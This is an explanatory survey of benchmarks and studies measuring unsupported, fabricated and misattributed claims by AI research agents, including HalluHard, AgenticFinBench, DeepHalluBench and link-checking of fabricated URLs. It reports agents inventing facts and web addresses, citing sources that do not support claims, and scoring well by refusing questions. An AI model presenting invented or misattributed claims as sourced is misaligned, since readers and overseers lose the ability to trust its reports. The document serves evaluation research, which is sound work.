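The language model can propose any answer, but it can't add its own assumptions. For example, it can't get a different crater verified just by asserting that the crater is larger.

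Ren proves two theorems about verified answers. The first is that every observation the proof relies on comes from a recorded tool call, and every other assumption comes from EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's standard axioms or the approved lifts for that table. This holds only if the proof file contains no other kinds of assumption, which a separate script can check afterwards without rerunning the language model. The second is that every step of an accepted proof follows from the declared assumptions under Lean's rules. Neither theorem guarantees that the table is correct or that the formal statement means the same as the question.

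The main comparison was between EG-VAR and an ordinary agent with the same tools and model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For these tests, EG-VAR received formal statements prepared in advance.

| Test | Ordinary agent | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary tables | 114 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Tables with wildly false values | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tables with slightly false values | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

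The prepared statements gave EG-VAR an advantage because they settled how to interpret each question. For example, one question asked "which time" had the lowest earthquake magnitude. The reference answer was a date, but the ordinary agent gave a time of day. On other questions, the ordinary agent left out a condition or averaged the wrong rows, whereas the prepared statement specified what to count. The six-question gap therefore reflects the more precise questions as well as the proofs.

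The altered tables test whether an answer follows the evidence when the evidence conflicts with what the model learned in training. One table gave Egypt a population of 12 and Yemen a population of about 25 million. In all three attempts, the ordinary agent looked up both numbers and still answered that Egypt's population was larger. EG-VAR answered Yemen, which is false but matches the table. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, followed the altered tables on all 40 questions with ordinary tools, so the benefit of a proof depends on the model.

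In real use, a model has to write the formal statement too. When Sonnet did this for the same 120 questions, EG-VAR matched the reference answer on 101 and gave no answer to eight, while the ordinary agent matched on 114. Ren attributes seven of the other 11 mismatches to ambiguous questions or benchmark mistakes, and four to Sonnet mistranslating the question. In those four cases, Lean accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. A related paper, *EG-VAR*, describes such an answer as "formally checked against the wrong empirical claim". With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, translation errors fell to two and matches rose to 105.

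EG-VAR also assumes that its tools and lifts are correct. If the code that reads the table has a bug, any wrong output enters the proof as a fact. If the lift for the crater table named the wrong column as the identifier, Lean could certify a wrong answer. One table of country populations needed 63 lifts. Language models wrote and criticised the lifts, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring problems but didn't edit individual entries, so "audited" in the paper mostly means reviewed by models.

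Ren expects the approach to work on databases and other structured sources, but tested it only on single tables. Web pages would be harder because the system would need a reliable tool for extracting facts from ordinary prose, such as "Chad's stepmother is Nicole" when proving who Kane Cornes's father is. That tool is usually a language model, and anything it misread would enter the proof as an observation.

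The proof would also need the usual assumptions about families, such as that brothers have the same father. Lean can't check whether these assumptions are true, but the proof would have to list them, so a reader could find and dispute them.

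## How are unsupported claims counted, and where do they arise?

A checker judges one claim at a time. To compare whole systems, researchers turn the verdicts into rates:

unsupported rate = unsupported claims / checkable claims

false rate = false claims / checkable claims

A checkable claim states a fact that someone could confirm or refute, so predictions, opinions and recommendations don't count. Suppose an agent writes a report on a company with 40 checkable claims, and an examiner knows both what evidence the agent held and what is true:

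| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Unsupported | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 5 | 40 |

The unsupported rate is 10/40 (25%), and the false rate is 5/40 (12.5%). Only three claims are both unsupported and false, and lowering one rate can raise the other. Deleting the seven claims that are true but unsupported would lower the unsupported rate to 3/33 (9%) but raise the false rate to 5/33 (15%).

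The rate also depends on which claims and which evidence the examiner includes. Suppose 30 of the 40 claims have a citation, and the cited page supports 27 of them. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise reports, would put "citation faithfulness" at 27/30, or 90%, and "claim groundedness" at 27/40, or 67.5%. The table counts 30 claims as supported because it accepts support from anything the agent retrieved, cited or not. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires a citation for every factual assertion, so the two denominators are the same.

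### A lower rate by saying less

An agent can reduce both rates by cutting its report to the ten safest claims. To detect this, an evaluation also needs a measure of completeness:

recall = necessary facts in the answer / necessary facts

If a complete answer needs 20 facts, and the full report contains 16 of them but the short one only 6, recall falls from 80% to 30%.

To decide which facts are necessary, *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses a model to extract facts from retrieved documents, rate each one's relevance to the question and importance to the topic, and keep the highest-rated as a list. It measures both recall of these facts and precision, the share of claims that are supported (one minus the unsupported rate). On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older model, made about eight claims for every fact on the list. It had the highest recall of the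 six models tested (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%).

A list of facts can't capture everything that makes an answer complete. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of a history whose milestones are all correct but in the wrong order.

Refusing to answer is the extreme case of saying less. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents on DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that includes 25 short-answer questions that have an answer and 25 altered to have none. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions but answered none of the others correctly. It still had the best overall score, 40%, ahead of OpenAI's agent, which got 28% of each kind right. An agent that refused every question would have scored 50%, so the overall score means little unless answerable and unanswerable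 questions are also scored separately.

### AgenticFinBench's two-stage audit

In November, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, measured support and truth separately. They gave 230 real financial questions to 18 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. A language model then split the answers into atomic claims, and an auditing agent checked each claim in two stages:

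1. **Provenance.** Does the agent's trace support the whole claim? Tool outputs count, and so do calculations from numbers in the trace. The agent's own reasoning does not.
2. **Verification.** Is the claim true? The auditor can reuse reliable material from the trace or search for other sources. It refutes a claim only if it finds evidence that conflicts with it.

The result is one of four outcomes. The examples come from the paper's cases:

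| Outcome | Supported by the trace? | Result of verification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any | Inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970, according to retrieved reading notes |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Verified | A correct definition of "cost of capital" that no tool returned |
| Unverified | No | Unverified | A range for property yields that the auditor could neither confirm nor refute |
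| Hallucinated | No | Refuted | A toy company's shares were up 16.6% for the year, when the retrieved data implied a fall of about 17% |

The inflation claim is false, since the book described in the notes gives about 2.5%. Zhou and colleagues still class it as grounded because the mistake came from the source. In the invented report, their method would count only the three claims that are both unsupported and false, giving a hallucination rate of 7.5%.

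This rate can leave out a large share of the false claims, because only ungrounded ones count as hallucinations. For Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, the auditor refuted about 50 ungrounded claims and 40 grounded ones.

The audit also shows what happens if a lack of support alone counts as hallucination. Depending on the agent, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, because the auditor verified them from other sources. Two agents near the ends of this range show how much the choice of measure matters:

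| Share of all claims | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 16.2% | 3.5% |
| – of which verified | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| – of which unverified | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| – of which refuted (hallucinated) | 0.03% | 0.62% |

The DeepSeek agent has a much lower unsupported rate than the GPT-6 agent, but its hallucination rate is about 20 times higher. At least one hallucination appeared in 41.7% of the DeepSeek agent's answers, compared with 0.9% of the GPT-6 agent's. Part of this gap arises because the DeepSeek agent made four times as many claims per answer.

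The verified claims are false alarms only for someone looking for falsehoods, because they are still unsupported.

Two of three financial experts independently labelled each claim in a sample, and the third settled disagreements. The auditor matched the final labels on 92.3% of claims for provenance and 91.6% for verification, about as often as the experts matched each other. But an error rate of almost 8% is as large as some agents' entire share of ungrounded claims, so small differences between agents could come from the auditor's errors.

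An incomplete log can also make a claim look ungrounded. Only 1% of the claims made by Seed-2.1-pro, running in a program called Trae Work, were counted as grounded, but the researchers had only a partial log of its work. They couldn't tell how many of the other claims lacked support and how many had support that the log didn't include.

### Comparing agents with a model that has no tools

A model that answers from its parameters has no tool outputs in its trace, so all of its claims are ungrounded under the provenance test, even if they are all true. An agent that retrieves anything relevant will therefore almost always have a lower unsupported rate, and comparing the rates doesn't show which system makes fewer mistakes. A fairer test would check both systems' claims against the same outside sources and compare the shares that are false or impossible to verify.

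Like a model without tools, the agents in AgenticFinBench apparently relied on what they had learned in training when a question was easy, and they were usually right. On the ten simplest questions, Claude Opus 5.5, running in a harness called DSH, made no grounded claims, but the auditor verified 96% of its claims. Across the 18 agents, about 36% of claims on the simpler questions were verified but ungrounded, compared with 13–16% on the harder ones. The simplest questions also had the smallest share of answers with a hallucination.

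Changing the harness can affect grounding more than changing the model. Zhou and colleagues compared three models in each of three harnesses. Differences between harnesses explained 28.6% of the variation in verified-but-ungrounded claims, while differences between models explained 8.8%. This is another reason to keep everything else fixed when testing a memory.

### Measuring how easy a report is to check

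A low unsupported rate doesn't guarantee that a person can find the support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which has four measures. The last column shows these measures for the invented report, also assuming that all 30 citations lead to stored passages and that the sources disagree on four points, of which the report mentions one.

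| Measure | Definition | Invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims | 30/40 = 75% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | 27/30 = 90% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions / all such conflicts | 1/4 = 25% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | For example, 5 minutes |

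Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a hypothetical agent that draws three claims from four sources. The agent scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency when it doesn't show its reasoning, and 1 on all three when it records each step and reports the conflicts. They haven't tested the standard on real systems.

Contradiction transparency would be the hardest to calculate, because someone first has to find every conflict among the sources. The standard also doesn't measure completeness, so a report with a single well-cited claim could get full marks for coverage and soundness. Audit effort is especially relevant to evidence memories, because it directly tests the claim that stored sources make an answer easier to check.

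### Errors across the whole research run

A final report doesn't show where its errors began, so DeepHalluBench scores the whole run. Zhan and colleagues treat a run as repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising. Their software divides the question into requirements, the plans into actions and the text into claims. It then compares the claims with the retrieved pages and the actions with the question.

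| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected requirements | Actions based on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

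A claim counts as fabricated if nothing in the recorded run supports it, and as misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does. For four of the agents, these two types together made up 22% to 23% of claims, but the mix differed. OpenAI's agent had about twice as many fabricated claims as misattributed ones, so correcting its citations would fix only a third of its problem claims, compared with two thirds for Salesforce's agent.

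DeepHalluBench has no equivalent of AgenticFinBench's second stage, so it can count a true statement that the model learned in training as "fabricated".

A separate score measures how badly an agent overlooks relevant material. The software groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. Each ignored group gets a penalty:

penalty = S × N / R

Each group of passages that the agent ignores adds S × N / R points to a total, where S is the number of passages in the group, R is its rank by relevance, and N is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used. For example, ignoring a group of three passages ranked second while using four less relevant groups would add 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 points. Dividing the total by an estimate of the worst possible total gives a score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Salesforce's agent scored 0.10 and Grok 0.48, though Salesforce's agent may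 have done better because it retrieved less.

The agents were more likely to ignore information that appeared in few places. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. They also used early search results more than later ones, even when the later results were more relevant.

Zhan and colleagues traced chains in which one hallucination led to another, for the three agents that showed enough of their work. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the hallucinations that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. An early check could stop such a hallucination before the agent builds on it.

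The benchmark's questions are unusually difficult because the researchers chose most of them after two other agents made errors on them. To test the scoring, two people labelled about 8,800 items from 20 runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers used the labels to revise the evaluator over three rounds, and the share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4%. They don't report a similar audit on new runs, so the 4% figure may be too low.

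### Tracing an error to one agent

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A planner writes an outline, researchers take notes on search results, and an orchestrator directs the others and usually writes or edits the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find out which of them introduced an error. Published in August, their method compares each agent's output only with the material that the agent received. A researcher who accurately repeats a false search summary passes, because the error began earlier. The method sorts mistakes into four types:

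- **Hallucination:** the agent's inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on a passage that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the inputs had citations, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They checked a sample of each agent's sentences and traced the citation problems in the final reports to their origin.

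| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Search summariser | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Reporter (writes the draft) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Orchestrator (edits it) | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
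| | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but far fewer errors in the final report were traced to the researcher. Many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report. The tracing method also undercounts errors by earlier agents, because it checks the orchestrator first and moves back only if the orchestrator's own work passes. If both agents made a mistake in the same sentence, the method counts only the orchestrator's.

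The systems also made different kinds of errors. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, which may explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test TrajectoryKit with a stronger model.

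Two annotators classified 50 sentences from AI-Q to validate the method. They agreed with a kappa of 0.71, and the method's label matched their final decision 76% of the time. Because about one label in four was wrong, the large differences between agents are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Which errors could an evidence memory prevent?

An evidence memory could prevent some errors that spread from one agent to the next. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary included a made-up US Space Force plan to put tracking data into shared databases. The researcher agent repeated the claim and cited real articles for it, and the orchestrator accurately passed it on. If the orchestrator had received the original text of the articles, it could have noticed that they didn't mention the plan.

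In a similar test on 50 questions, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the pages that the notes cited. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality barely changed. But just telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so either gain could be partly due to chance.

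The instruction to cite sources also changed the orchestrator's mix of errors. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, while other citation mistakes rose from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator apparently cited more often, but not always correctly. VeriTrace addresses incorrect citations more directly by attaching an evidence ID to each planned claim.

| Error | Could an evidence memory prevent it? |
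|---|---|
| An agent invents a detail while taking notes | Often, if the writer works from the original text |
| The writer loses or confuses a citation | Often, if each claim keeps its evidence ID |
| The agent overlooks a relevant page | Sometimes, because the page stays available, but something still has to select it |
| The writer adds a detail of its own | Only with a check of the finished claims |
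| The planner ignores part of the question | No, unless the system also checks the evidence against the question |

An evidence memory can also introduce errors. MS-Agent saves notes much like evidence records, each with an ID and a source address. Its final reports sometimes cited a note's ID instead of the source, which was useless to readers who couldn't open the notes. Software could prevent this by replacing each ID with the source's address before the report is released.

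## Do tools reduce unsupported claims compared with the model's own knowledge?

Search tools usually reduce unsupported claims on questions where the model's own knowledge is weak, but the size of the reduction varies widely between models. The most detailed evidence comes from HalluHard, published in February 2026. Web search halved the share of claims that failed HalluHard's checks for one leading model of the time and reduced it by less than a third for another.

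HalluHard and the other studies in this section test access to tools. None of them varies how a system stores or selects what it finds, so they can't show whether an evidence memory helps.

### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One of the academic research questions is how survival analysis (the statistics of how long something takes to happen) handles cases with incomplete data. After the model answers, a second model asks a follow-up question, and the conversation continues for three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

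For law, research and medicine, the judging works like this:

1. A language model extracts atomic claims with their references, and the researchers sample five claims from each response.
2. For each claim, a planner searches the web up to five times and opens the full text of promising sources, including PDFs.
3. A judge model reads the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and gives two verdicts. Does the cited source exist as described, and does it support the claim?

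A claim fails if either verdict is negative. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it says the answers should not change over time. A judge that saw only the title and a search snippet could easily have passed this claim.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist. One invented function is enough to fail the whole response.

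To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of reference verdicts and 87.9% of content verdicts. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts. The check covered only research questions, so the judge's accuracy may differ in law and medicine.

### What search changed

The comparison covers two models, GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5. It excludes Gemini, because the judge couldn't open the links its search returned, and the open-weight models, because they had no built-in search. The table shows the share of claims that failed or, for programming, the share of responses that failed.

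| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| **Average** | **53.8%** | **38.2%** | **60.0%** | **30.2%** |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where both models had done worst without it. With search, Opus had a failure rate of about 30% in every subject, while GPT-5.2 still failed on about half of its research and medical claims.

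The average gives each subject equal weight and mixes two units, claims and whole responses. Without programming, the average falls from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

The rate rose with search in two cases, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. Both changes could easily be chance. The researchers judged up to 1,500 claims per subject and 600 programming responses for each version of a model, which gives a 95% margin for a difference of about 3.4 points for law and 5 points for programming. The real margins are probably wider, because answers in the same conversation tend to share mistakes. Search probably made little difference in either case, and there is no good evidence that it did harm.

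More reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate on law, but search didn't. Without search, the model failed 46.4% of the time with reasoning turned off, 33.5% at the default setting and 25.7% at the highest setting. That last rate was about ten percentage points lower than the rate at the default setting with search. Many of the legal questions resemble bar-exam problems, which depend on applying well-known rules, so search may have had little to add. More reasoning made almost no difference to Opus on the same questions.

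### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues also split the failures on research questions by type. Reference failures, in which the source doesn't exist or the details are wrong, fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content failures, in which the source doesn't support the claim, fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

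These two types overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall failure rate leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them:

| Share of research claims | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrongly described | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
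| Real source, but it doesn't support the claim | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Passed both checks | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing sources that don't exist. Misattribution to real sources halved for Opus but stayed at about 46% of all claims for GPT-5.2. However, search gave GPT-5.2 many more real sources to cite, and among its claims with a real source, the share that the source failed to support fell from 66% to 49%.

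A model can cite a paper correctly after seeing only its title and a snippet, but it needs the text to get the details right. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The judge could open them, so it could catch errors in details that the models couldn't check.

This may also explain why Opus did better than GPT-5.2. Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. If so, some of Opus's advantage came from choosing sources it could read, and GPT-5.2 might have done much better with a tool that opened PDFs. A reader who wants the original research may still find an encyclopedia article less useful, even if it supports the claim.

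Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation. At each turn, the model receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes, which are not marked as mistakes. Failure rates tended to rise in later turns on subjects that required citations but fell on programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

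### Does the citation rule exaggerate the gain?

A model without search has to cite from memory, so it can fail HalluHard's test even when its claim is true. For example, it might correctly explain how survival analysis treats patients who leave a study early, but give the wrong title for the textbook it cites. With search, it could make the same claim, copy the title from a web page and pass.

HalluHard doesn't report how many failed claims were true. In AgenticFinBench's audit of financial answers, a large share of the unsupported claims were true, so the share could be high in HalluHard too.

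One rough test is to assume that every claim with a reference failure was true and only its citation was bad. Opus's failure rate on research questions would then fall from 45.4% without search to 22.6% with it, still a large improvement. GPT-5.2's would fall only from 47.2% to 46.2%, so its entire gain on these questions could in principle come from better citations for claims that were already true. This assumption is extreme, since a model that invents a source has often invented the finding as well. But the test also misses some true claims that failed because of their citations, since a model working from memory may attach a true claim to a real but irrelevant paper.

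The programming questions avoid the problem because they test whether a package or function exists and don't require a citation. Search halved GPT-5.2's failure rate on these questions, from about 193 of 600 responses to 95. This is good evidence that search can reduce actual errors as well as citation errors, though not for every model, since Opus had no such gain.

The choice of questions, by contrast, favours the model without search. Fan and colleagues used research papers published up to 2023 and medical guidelines that were public before then, so that the models would probably have seen them in training. A test with questions about last month's events would give search a much bigger advantage.

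Search has few errors to correct on easy, well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% without browsing on LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers on widely covered topics. OpenAI measured rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its 2025 models with browsing on LongFact and a similar benchmark, FActScore. On HalluHard, however, the strongest GPT-5 configuration without search had a rate of 64.8%. How much tools help therefore depends heavily on whether the questions concern common knowledge or the details of a particular paper.

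How much tools help also depends on how good the model is without them. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking failed on 53.8% of HalluHard, 11 points less than the earlier GPT-5-thinking. That difference is about two-thirds of what GPT-5.2-thinking gained from search. As models learn more in training, search has fewer mistakes to correct, but the agent can still misread a page or trust a bad one. Beyond some point, search could make answers worse on subjects the model already knows well. HalluHard's results for late-2025 models can't show whether today's models have reached that point.

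### Models without tools differ in how often they guess

The baseline of the model's own knowledge also depends on whether the model guesses or abstains when it doesn't know something. HalluHard gives models little reason to abstain, since it asks for long, open-ended answers. Fan and colleagues found much more abstention in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Models tended to decline questions about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, but they were more likely to guess about obscure real ones, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

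HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls these obscure subjects a "dangerous middle zone". The training data contains traces of them, so the question seems answerable, and the model fills in the missing details with whatever is most likely. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that guessing is worthwhile whenever there is some chance of being right.

Models also differ in how readily they abstain. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning turned on, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

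These differences affect what tools can achieve. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Of the remaining 40, one model guesses wrongly on 24 and declines to answer 16, while the other guesses wrongly on two and declines 38.

A perfect search tool could remove 24 errors from the first model but only two from the second. The second model would benefit mainly from being able to answer the 38 questions it had declined. Comparing rates of unsupported claims would miss almost all of this benefit and could make the tool look useless for the second, more cautious model.

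### Fabricated web addresses

Even with search, both models in HalluHard cited a missing or wrongly described source for about 6% to 7% of their research claims. The simplest case is a web address that never existed, which software can check for without judging what a page means.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to 100 research tasks. If a page didn't load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They classed the address as stale if the archive had any copy, and as fabricated if it had none.

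By this measure, 10.7% of the addresses from two deep research agents were fabricated, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. It would be easy to conclude that longer research leads to more invention. But the results by company don't support such a general rule:

| Company | Models with ordinary search | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.6–4.8% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.4–8.8% | 3.5% |
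| Anthropic | 3.0–3.2% | Not tested |

Google's agent fabricated web addresses more often than Google's ordinary search models did, while OpenAI's agent fabricated them less often than OpenAI's ordinary search models. The two agents' combined fabrication rate of 10.7% mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the addresses. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per task, of which about 15 were fabricated. OpenAI's agent cited about 41 per task and fabricated one or two.

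Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working through many steps may blend parts of real web addresses into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent might avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They couldn't test either idea because the companies don't disclose how the agents work. Software could easily enforce a rule that agents cite only visited pages, since the agent's tool calls already list every page it opened.

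A model with a search tool may still cite web addresses that didn't come from it. The four OpenAI models with ordinary search cited about 110 addresses that didn't load, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Search engines sometimes return pages that have since disappeared, so we would expect at least a few of these addresses to be pages that once existed. Rao and colleagues take the absence of such pages as a sign that these models wrote some addresses without drawing on search results.

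The count of fabricated addresses is approximate. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but their method can also overcount. A real page that the archive never copied would look fabricated once it went offline, and so would a working page that timed out during the test. They later used a real browser to open a sample of 600 addresses whose results were unclear, and 89% either worked or were only blocked to automated visitors. That sample came from a different set of answers, but it suggests that some of the "fabricated" addresses may be real.

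All ten systems had search, so the study doesn't show how many web addresses the same models would invent without it. The researchers also didn't check whether the working pages supported the claims. In HalluHard's research questions, citing a real page that didn't support the claim was by far the more common failure once models could search.

Dead links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program called urlhealth, which reports whether an address works and whether the archive has a copy. The models could check their citations and replace the bad ones before finishing. On 435 questions written by experts, the share of dead links fell as follows:

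| Model | Without the link checker | With the link checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. For GPT-5.1's final answers, the paper gives a fabrication rate of 1.8%, which can't be right if only 0.6% of the links were dead. The checker also couldn't determine the status of between 10% and 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked it or required payment.

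A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the same tool. It called the checker but often proposed the same bad addresses again despite the result. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still dead and 48 fabricated addresses remained, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

Even a perfect link checker would not solve the larger problem from HalluHard, because a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, whether or not that page supports the claim.

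## Does a separate evidence memory help more than tools alone?

To isolate the effect of an evidence memory, a researcher would record an agent's searches once and then have the same model write the answer four times, from different material:

| Version | What the writer gets | What the step from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The question | – |
| Raw trace | The question and the whole trace | The effect of tools |
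| Filtered evidence | The question and a set of evidence records | The effect of filtering |
| Filtered and checked | The same, with a check of each claim before release | The effect of checking |

All the answers would come from one recorded run, so better searching couldn't explain any difference between the last three. The same model would also do the filtering and checking. The raw-trace writer would get as much computation as the others, which it could use to reread the trace and revise its draft.

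A judge would then compare every claim in all four answers with the full trace. The no-evidence answer would get credit for any claim that the trace supports, so it wouldn't fail automatically. The judge would also count the necessary facts in each answer, since a writer can avoid unsupported claims by saying less. A fifth version, the raw trace with a claim check, would show whether checking works just as well without a memory.

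The studies in earlier sections cover parts of this design. HalluHard's comparison of models with and without search measures only the effect of tools, and EvidenceLoop changed the search, memory and checking together. EChO-Agent's ablation comes close to testing all four versions, but it mainly measured accuracy and used a second model as the filter. EviSeek's replay experiment held the search fixed, and selecting evidence helped, but the experiment used only one model and the evidence was images.

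### Replacing only the report writer

For long reports, the best evidence dates from August. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, took three existing deep research systems and replaced only the component that writes the report. The new component, ClaimWriter, works in three steps:

1. It extracts facts from the sources.
2. It maps the facts to an outline that it derives from the user's question.
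3. It drafts each section from claims that carry links to their sources.

Suppose the question is whether heat pumps work in cold climates. With invented facts, the material might look like this after the mapping step:

| Extracted fact | Source | Section of the outline |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps in a 20-home trial kept working at −20 °C | Trial report | Performance in the cold |
| The same pumps used twice as much power at −20 °C as at 0 °C | Trial report | Running costs |
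| A grant covers a third of the purchase price | Government page | Purchase price |

Two sections use facts from the trial report, and each fact keeps its link to the report. When ClaimWriter drafts the section on running costs, it uses the fact about power use without having to find it again in a long report. VeriTrace also ties claims to records before writing, but it was never tested without that step.

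Wu built an audit called ClaimProbe to evaluate the results. It splits a report into claims, compares them with the evidence the system retrieved, and measures hallucination, misattribution, citation hygiene (roughly, whether the citations are in good order) and the recall of necessary facts.

With ClaimWriter, hallucination was 2.6 to 4.5 times lower and necessary-fact recall was 1.2 to 1.7 times higher. The reports "largely" kept their overall quality, which suggests a small loss. ClaimProbe also showed that strong systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their scores on ordinary quality rubrics stayed stable.

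The practical value of these ratios depends on the starting hallucination rate. In a report with 100 claims, a system that started with 30 hallucinations would end up with about 7 to 12, while one that started with 5 would end up with 1 or 2.

The rise in recall makes the result more convincing. If ClaimWriter had reduced hallucination by leaving out risky claims, its reports would probably have contained fewer necessary facts.

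ClaimProbe compares claims with retrieved evidence, so the claims it labels as hallucinations are closer to unsupported than to false. Many of the claims that disappeared may have been true, as many of the unsupported claims in *AgenticFinBench* were. A report without them is easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

The experiment also tests ClaimWriter's whole writing process, which adds an extraction step, a new outline and section-by-section drafting. Any of these could help even if the writer could still see everything else. The old writers may not have worked from raw traces either, since many deep research systems, such as Nvidia's AI-Q, already pass notes to the writer. A useful control would let the old writer draft one section at a time with as many model calls as ClaimWriter.

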